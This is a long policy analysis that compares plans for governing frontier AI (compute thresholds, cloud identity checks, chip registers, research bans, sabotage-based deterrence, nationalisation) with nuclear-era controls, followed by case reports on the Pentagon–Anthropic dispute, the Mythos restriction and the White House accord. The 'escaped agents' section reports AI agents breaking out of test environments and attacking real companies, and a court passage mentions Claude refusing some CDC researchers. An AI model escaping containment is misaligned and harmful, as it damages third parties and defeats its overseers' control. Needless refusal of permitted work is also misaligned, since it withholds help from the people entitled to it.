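A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

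Anthropic's plan would also start at 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth of the 160,000-chip training run in the earlier example. It would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The financial thresholds weaken that accusation because they exclude start-ups.

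The evaluators would get an unredacted copy of the company's latest risk report, access to its most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. They would then publish their own assessment. The company would have to report on its risks every six months, including risks from models it uses only internally, and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. It would also need a security programme to protect its models from outside thieves and disloyal staff. Customers would notice little of this, but the company would also have to look for distillation, which it can detect only by monitoring how they use its models.

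Amodei writes that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Anthropic's framework is more tentative and gives lawmakers a list of options. Under some, the agency could act only on specified violations or would have to sue the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release.

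A blocking order works for a model that a company runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the company has published them, so the agency would have to act before publication. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill posted by Rep. Trahan's office, defines deployment to include making a model available to others for modification or copying, which would seem to cover publishing weights. A law that combined this definition with a power to block deployment would let officials forbid publication in advance, which would raise constitutional problems.

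### When the threshold has to fall

Supporters of compute thresholds often say the rules will affect only a few firms. This is true of Anthropic's proposal at first, since few companies pass both its compute test and its financial test. But the compute threshold already misses some capable models. Kimi K2.5, for example, slightly outscored Grok 4, yet by Epoch's estimates its training run was too small for the rules to cover.

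Suppose a regulator wants to keep covering every model at least as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the regulator has to lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 3.7 × 10²³ after three.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10²² operations in 7.3 days. The same chips would take 37 times as long, or about nine months, to do 3.7 × 10²³. After three years, the compute test alone would therefore cover a university department or medium-sized company that ran half a million dollars' worth of chips for nine months.

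Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would exempt large models that can't do anything dangerous. But somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do, so small developers would still face some testing.

The money tests would keep the number of regulated firms low however far the compute threshold fell, because they would exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model, even if it planned to publish the weights. So the claim that the rules apply to only a few firms holds as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. Once they become cheap to train, it holds only if the government is willing to exempt the small developers who build them.

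### Identity checks for cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government could ask those companies who is training large models. Banks already have to identify their customers, and "know your customer" rules would extend this duty to cloud companies.

The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they connected from. A company can't tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them. The proposal also covered storage and ordinary processing, including free trials, so someone renting a small server to host a website would have been asked too.

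A narrower rule would check only customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 10²² operations cost about $7,000, the price of renting 16 H100s for 7.3 days. At the same speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. A threshold of 10²⁵ would affect companies with serious AI budgets, few of which would mind showing a registration certificate, but a threshold of 10²² would also affect graduate students.

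A customer could avoid the check by splitting the work among several cloud companies or renting through shell companies. To stop this, cloud companies would have to pool their records or send them to the government, creating a central register of who rents computers. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have AI companies check the identities of people who use their models, but they say no technical fix will solve the problem of validating that information.

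The closest nuclear precedent for checking the identity of cloud customers is the licence that uranium dealers needed after 1946, though there were far fewer dealers than there are cloud customers. Showing identification is a mild burden that people already accept when they open a bank account. The burden becomes more serious if officials also want to know what each customer is computing.

### A register of chips

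Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of high-end AI chips to get a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move to the government. Officials would visit data centres, monitor them with tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that owners had scrapped their old chips. A chip might also need regular permission over the internet to keep working, and could shut itself down if somebody moved it across a forbidden border.

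Scher and colleagues go further and want to know about every sizeable group of chips in the world. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the training code and data. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce these limits, the draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would list the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips.

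The draft would not nationalise anything. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep its present owner, but it would have inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Satellites won't find 16 chips, so governments would have to use sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and police investigations. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery can easily detect undeclared data centres, but this looks too optimistic given that software missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in the test.

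Nuclear inspectors cover about 700 facilities. Nobody knows how many places have chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, but universities, banks, film studios and hospitals can all afford them. The draft sets the threshold at 16 partly to exclude hobbyists, since very few individuals own that many. The register would still cover a very broad range of organisations, and it would be backed by an international inspectorate.

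### Can chips prove what they are doing without revealing it?

The usual reply to worries about privacy is that inspectors don't need to read anyone's data, only to know whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Engineers may be able to determine that without seeing the data.

One method is to connect a data centre's chips through slow cables, which an inspector can check without seeing the data. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, so customers can use existing models but can't train a large new one.

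In another method, the operator declares what the chips have been doing, and inspectors rerun part of the work to see whether they get the same result. This reveals more, because whoever or whatever repeats the calculation needs the data. In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that would read everything on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules.

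The chips might also measure their own work and send a signed report, much like Baker's tamper-evident log. Some current chips can already protect a customer's data and prove which software they are running. Engineers designed these features to protect business customers from hackers, so they may not stop a government that has physical possession of the chip and a large budget for cheating.

In a 2024 report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure against an opponent that had a capable state's resources and would suffer badly if caught cheating. They thought weaker versions might be ready in months. When Scher and colleagues reviewed the estimate more than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and assumed the work would take another two to five years. They think adding the mechanism to existing chips could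 take only one or two years if governments already know where the chips are. Both groups would like the technology to exist, which may make their forecasts optimistic.

Until it does, the draft treaty relies on inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. If the inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues point out that other industries already have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two in every American commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without a government meat inspector on site. Unlike meat inspectors, though, chip inspectors could come across thousands of customers' private files.

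Privacy-preserving verification would help most with a limit on training, where the inspector's question has a simple answer. It would help much less against misuse of a finished model, because a chemist and a poisoner may run similar computations on the same chip, and an inspector could only tell them apart by looking at what they ask the model. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor the use of existing models, and that monitoring would get harder as models improved.

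### Restricting the research

Suppose the treaty had limited only chips, and methods kept improving by a factor of three a year. To hold capability at the same level, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. A single discovery could make such a cut necessary sooner. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

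They conclude that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the research continued. They would ban the research because they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

The research ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. People could not fund, teach or publish forbidden work. Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or weather forecasting, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international office would decide which research was banned and could revise that decision.

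Scher and colleagues compare this to Restricted Data, but they are asking for more than American officials got. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave up on a general rule for private researchers, whereas the draft would apply to people who had never worked for a government, in a field that universities teach to a great many students.

Fewer people might be under close watch than in the Cold War. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. All these figures are below the 200,000 people investigators checked for the AEC, most of whom had or wanted jobs in the nuclear programme. Under the draft, governments would monitor where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Researchers could face this because of work that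 was legal when they did it.

Under the proposal, these measures are meant to be as non-invasive as possible, people who report violations would receive rewards and asylum, and penalties might need to be severe. Tens of millions of people know at least the basics of AI, so limiting the measures to the few thousand who matter most would take restraint, particularly after someone outside that group made a discovery.

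### Clearances for a government project

Aschenbrenner would restrict far fewer people, but more tightly. In *IV. The Project*, he writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and imagines the final work happening in a sealed facility for secret information. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to be as secure as the B-21 bomber programme. That implies security clearances, isolated computers, and researchers who know only their own part of the work.

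Dubach calls this a demand for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner himself compares it to the government's relationship with defence contractors, which resembles how the AEC ran Oak Ridge and Hanford. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also recommended long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, so neither plan necessarily involves seizing anything. The engineers would stay at their companies and work on what the government chose.

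Hendrycks and colleagues object that the security would drive away the people the project needs. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would have trouble passing a security check. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that can stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, because trying to stop a superpower could take years and might fail.

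Even this lighter version would involve more checking of staff than companies do now. Hendrycks and colleagues want to relax the laws that limit background checks and have the government circulate information about dismissed employees it considers high security risks. Those employees might never work in AI again, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe anything like the hearings the AEC began holding for rejected applicants in 1950.

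If a government project guards only its own laboratory and outside companies catch up within months, the government has to stay ahead of them indefinitely or restrict them as well. Aschenbrenner's plan would limit security to the project's laboratory only if the project's lead grew so quickly that other developers no longer mattered.

### Enforcement by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrence system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to dominance, or close to losing control of its AI, would damage the rival's project. Because each side expects this, neither tries for dominance.

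The attacks would escalate. Spies first read the developer's internal messages. Hackers or bribed employees then quietly spoil a training run, perhaps by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, the state openly launches a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and may finally bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary, but they recommend building large data centres away from cities in case it happens. They also hope states will agree to inspections to avoid sabotage.

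In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. They argue that a state may not be able to see how far a rival's AI project has progressed, and that an attack may not set the rival back for long. States could also disagree about whether a training run had become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. A developer can keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere, so destroying a data centre may delay the project by months rather than end it.

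The quiet attacks also work poorly as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, since a victim may never realise that someone has tampered with one. But a threat deters only those who know about it. If a state announced in general terms that it was ready to sabotage rivals, as the paper recommends, those rivals would search their systems and guard them better.

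Deterrence of this kind seems to involve little inspection, since it needs no treaty or inspectorate. Foreign intelligence services do the monitoring instead. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies would require only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. The scientists worth watching during the Cold War mostly worked on government programmes, whereas under MAIM they would work for private companies whose machines also hold customers' secrets.

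The halt would also ultimately depend on force. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but their draft treaty allows members to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, including in countries that never signed. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. MIRI's researchers argue that a coalition could control countries outside the treaty because it would hold the advanced chips, the factories and access to cloud computing.

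Leaving the agreement would also be difficult, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea, by contrast, kept its reactors when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Doing without nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal would require the least inspection. They argue that restricting AI to a few organizations gets harder every year as models get cheaper, and makes everyone else depend on those organizations. They also think a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. When a model writes an email, it may lack the information to distinguish fraud from honest use, so email filters, banks and browsers may be better placed to catch the fraud.

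Some proposals call for reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences in the places attackers would target. These measures resemble ordinary cybersecurity and public health, but some would still create checks on civilians. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen their customers to prevent anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. The people they check are biologists, who may never have used a frontier model.

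Anthropic wants resilience as well as testing, and warns that stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Scher and colleagues reply that defences won't be enough. They write that attackers may keep the advantage in biology, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a period when they can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet used AI to repair.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on their forecast that people and institutions will take decades to put AI to use, which would leave time to repair the weak points. They also doubt that a superintelligence could suddenly outrun human control. If they're wrong about that, defences such as email filters won't help much. They leave the computers and the researchers alone because they think society can live with what those researchers produce.

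### Which plans go beyond the Cold War

In computing, most plans to slow the spread of AI would go further than nuclear controls did. Hendrycks and colleagues would track privately owned chips through every resale, and Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to anyone with about half a million dollars' worth of chips. Identity checks would cover far more customers than uranium licences did, though the checks would be lighter. Cold War officials guarded huge sites with an obvious purpose, and did not need a register of machines that offices use.

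The halt is the only plan that would clearly restrict speech more than nuclear controls did. It would prohibit teaching and publishing even by people who had never held secret information. The Atomic Energy Act was almost as broad on paper, but officials rarely tried to use it against outsiders who hadn't agreed to secrecy. Anthropic's plan would leave research alone, except for a possible ban on publishing particular model weights.

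The comparison is more mixed for industry. A government project would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) arrangements with its contractors, except that it would absorb companies with large commercial businesses. Anthropic proposes requiring less of companies than the AEC required of the firms under it, with no public ownership, security clearances or approval of subcontractors. The halt would leave the companies privately owned but forbid them to build their next product.

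These results depend on how quickly methods improve and how a government responds. It could restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that it can keep monitoring a limited number of machines. It could leave research unrestricted and keep lowering the threshold until it covered small laboratories and eventually homes, though even that would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras. Or it could let older capabilities spread and rely on defences. Anthropic's plan stays narrower than nuclear controls only if dangerous models remain expensive or the government chooses the third option. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, Scher and colleagues would also want controls on running it, which they say would be more invasive than anything in their draft.

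A proposal also shows only the rules its backers ask for, which could change after adoption. Scher and colleagues want a narrow research ban, but their draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change which research is forbidden, for 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. The United States and China could then make the change permanent. The agency Anthropic proposes would review each year which developers it covered. Officials whose job is to prevent a catastrophe have more reason to widen the rules than to narrow them.

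Legislators may favor less demanding rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that required roughly what companies already did became law.

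## Case reports: how governments have dealt with private AI developers

Most plans for controlling AI would need new laws. Until legislatures pass them, officials must rely on their existing powers. They can refuse to buy from a company, restrict its exports, investigate it or ask it for promises. American presidents can also issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress.

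### Executive orders since 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023 treated the largest developers a little like nuclear licensees. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the weights from theft, and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, had to report the clusters' size and location.

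President Biden required AI developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president steer industry for national defence and collect information about it. Only a handful of companies had anything to report, and none needed permission to train a model.

The Atomic Energy Commission's powers came from a statute, while the requirement that AI developers report to the government came from an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

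### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had therefore already accepted the kind of security check that wartime contractors went through.

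Anthropic's terms of use let the military analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions were only promises in a contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a request.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. It kept its restriction on autonomous killing, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, and its restriction on surveillance, arguing that existing law didn't anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

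Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. It's hard to see how Anthropic could be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act allows it.

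Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic much of its computing power and also sell to the Pentagon. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out to contractors that neither post cited a legal authority. Agencies still began to comply within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

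The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July. Because Anthropic could afford to lose the government as a customer, officials targeted its business with other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

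### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon formalized the designation in letters in early March, using two laws. The first, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. In a four-page memo giving the reasons for the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a model already installed on military systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

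Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the company didn't fit the definition in Section 3252.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require one. The test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can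 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malicious intent.

The two courts also weighed the same incidents differently. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply an altered update.

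The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a buyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. An army needs to know that its software will work. But that would justify choosing another supplier, which Lin's orders allowed.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests and replace old models with new ones. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A defence secretary in a dispute with another company could probably make much the same argument against it.

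For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

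In 2026 members of the public could pay to use Claude while the Pentagon was removing it from its own computers, which is nearly the reverse of a government monopoly on nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

While it was suing the government, Anthropic made a decision that the state would have made in the nuclear case. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

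Lin's August order records that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use its Mythos model. Anthropic later gave government partners access. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency, part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk, had begun deploying it.

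No official ordered Anthropic to impose the restriction. A column in the Hindustan Times' *AI wars* argues that Anthropic acted to limit its own liability, and that the delay let responsible organisations fix weaknesses before others could exploit them. It also argues that if the companies are right about how powerful their models will become, Washington may insist on monopolising the strongest capabilities.

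The restriction gave defenders early use of the better model, which export controls and clearances could not have done that month. But Anthropic chose which organisations counted as trustworthy, and a hospital that didn't get access had no official to appeal to. Anthropic could also restrict only its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a similar jump in hacking ability that month, so the benefit depended on what OpenAI decided to do with it.

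Unlike Szilard, Anthropic could keep its own work private without anyone else's agreement. But it had no more power over its competitors than Szilard had over Joliot.

### Private custody and the escaped agents

In July 2026, several companies learned that they had contained their own models poorly. Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test, according to its August report. Anthropic then checked its logs and found that its models had escaped test environments three times and attacked real companies. Daalder emphasises that Anthropic checked only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The tests went back to April, so some intrusions may have gone unnoticed for months.

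A nuclear inspector would consider this a failure of custody. The AI companies logged what their agents did, but nobody inside had read the logs carefully enough, and no outsider had a duty to check them, whereas inspectors have a duty to check plutonium accounts.

State custody wouldn't necessarily have prevented the intrusions. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from an army laboratory in 1945 and didn't confess until 1950. A government laboratory could misconfigure a test as easily as a private one, and it would have more power to keep the mistake secret. The intrusions are therefore better evidence for independent inspection than for public ownership.

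Companies decided most of what happened next. OpenAI paused some of its training and brought in outside researchers to study the attack. The government used its investigative powers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and at the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry. The FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

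### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". Each would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

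The accord resembles the regulation of company accounts more than the Atomic Energy Act. Like the accord, the law Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud relied on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. But executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison under that law, whereas a company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure is a real risk for a company that sells to the government, as Anthropic had found out in February.

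Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows about audits and disclosure. His current job also puts AI oversight closer to the intelligence agencies. Without Congress, a president can appoint someone to supervise a voluntary accord, but he can't give that person the Atomic Energy Commission's power to license private companies.

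### China controls speech but lets the weights go

China's government has much wider powers over companies and publications than the American government. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer a chatbot to the public to register it and pass a security assessment. The chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard explains how to test the answers. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and has to get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked.

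The state also controls companies less formally. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Financial Times reported the same year that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off some customised, humanlike AI agents before new rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post.

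A government with this much power could presumably stop its companies from publishing model weights, but those companies publish the best open-weight models in the world.

One explanation is that the 2023 rules are meant to control what the Chinese public reads. They exempt research and development that isn't offered to people in China, so they don't treat a file of weights as dangerous in itself. They weren't written to stop a foreigner from downloading a Chinese model and removing its political restrictions.

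The companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. They are short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and customers who download a model run it on their own chips. Publishing weights also wins users who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. The Hindustan Times column notes that even very large American companies use these models to save money and to avoid exposing their data to the big American laboratories. Beijing gains influence when foreign businesses build on Chinese technology, and its official AI plans encourage open-source development.

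For now, Beijing apparently thinks it gains more from spreading its companies' models than from guarding them, which suggests that a powerful state practises nonproliferation only if it wants to. Its policy could change if it came to see model weights as a military asset or a danger at home.

### Should the state own the developers?

Demands for public ownership grew after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Daalder proposes that Amodei and his investors offer the company to the European Union instead of selling shares to the public. He says some people think a public sale could raise a trillion dollars, which is several times the EU's annual budget. The US government can also block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, and it would probably block this one.

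In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the American journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the United States should take over the whole industry. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't control. Anthropic is promoting a draft bill that would have regulators block models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, which Ackerman attacks as permission to kill up to 50. That isn't quite fair, since a company would still face lawsuits and criminal law for smaller disasters, and California's 2025 law uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. His broader complaint, that the companies are helping to write their own rules, is harder to dismiss.

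Some readers thought Ackerman wanted to buy the owners out, but he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that they should get nothing, and that the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory". The Act is poorly suited to that purpose because Congress let its power to requisition property expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Ackerman's plan would therefore need a new law, and the owners would probably still get a lot of money, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

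Adam Thierer opposes public ownership of AI companies in every form. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns a company outright, from "soft" versions such as shares or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and Thierer cites reports that Trump administration officials have discussed smaller stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks any of these arrangements would lead officials to decide which companies and technical methods deserve support, and that competition decides this better. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

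The history of the nuclear industry partly supports his view. American power companies settled early on one type of reactor, largely because the Navy had developed it for submarines. But he groups together arrangements that would work differently. A government that owned a laboratory outright could decide to release nothing, while one with a 10 percent stake would make money whenever the company sold more. It might therefore be less willing to block a profitable model than a regulator with no shares.

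Public ownership would also move power from a chief executive to a president. Gibbons points out that people already worry about how much control one person has over nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. A supporter of nationalisation needs to explain why the same person should also control the most capable AI. Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation could leave that state in charge of the technology.

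### A weapon or an industrial revolution?

The Pentagon dispute prompted the most direct argument about whether AI belongs in private hands. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that a private company built the atomic bomb in 1945. Truman wants to buy two bombs to end the war. The company's board is uneasy about using them on cities, so it offers him a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, while the company keeps its own arsenal without the switch.

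Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He admits it isn't obvious what Truman should do, but argues that anyone who believes AI is like a nuclear weapon can't also treat it as ordinary private property. Critics of the government have to say who else should decide how the military uses AI, and why.

That is a good challenge to Amodei, who has made the comparison himself, but the story changes some important facts of the dispute. In the story, Truman has only one possible supplier, and the company controls a switch in the bomb. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

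The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, compares AI to industrialisation rather than to a weapon. Factories made explosives, poison gas and tanks, and helped decide which countries won wars. Governments responded by controlling specific products, such as chemical weapons, and inspecting specific hazards, such as boilers. They mostly let private owners run the factories, though in wartime they told many owners what to make.

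Comparing AI to industry fits the way people use it today much better than comparing it to the bomb, but it may fit less well later. A factory can't be copied a million times overnight, and it can't leave its premises to attack another company. If one model could do catastrophic harm by itself, comparing it to a steelworks would be as misleading as comparing a chatbot to a bomb. The two sides are partly arguing about different systems, one about what companies sell now and the other about what they say they are building.

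### How far governments have gone

| Case | Instrument | Who decided | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rules, 2023–25 | Executive order | President | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and owners of very large clusters |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Purchasing rules and two statutes | President and defence secretary, then the courts | Anthropic and defence contractors using its models |
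| Mythos restriction, 2026 | None | Anthropic | Nobody else |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary promise | President and six companies | Nobody, legally |
| China's rules since 2023 | Regulation | Internet regulator and other agencies | Everyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public |

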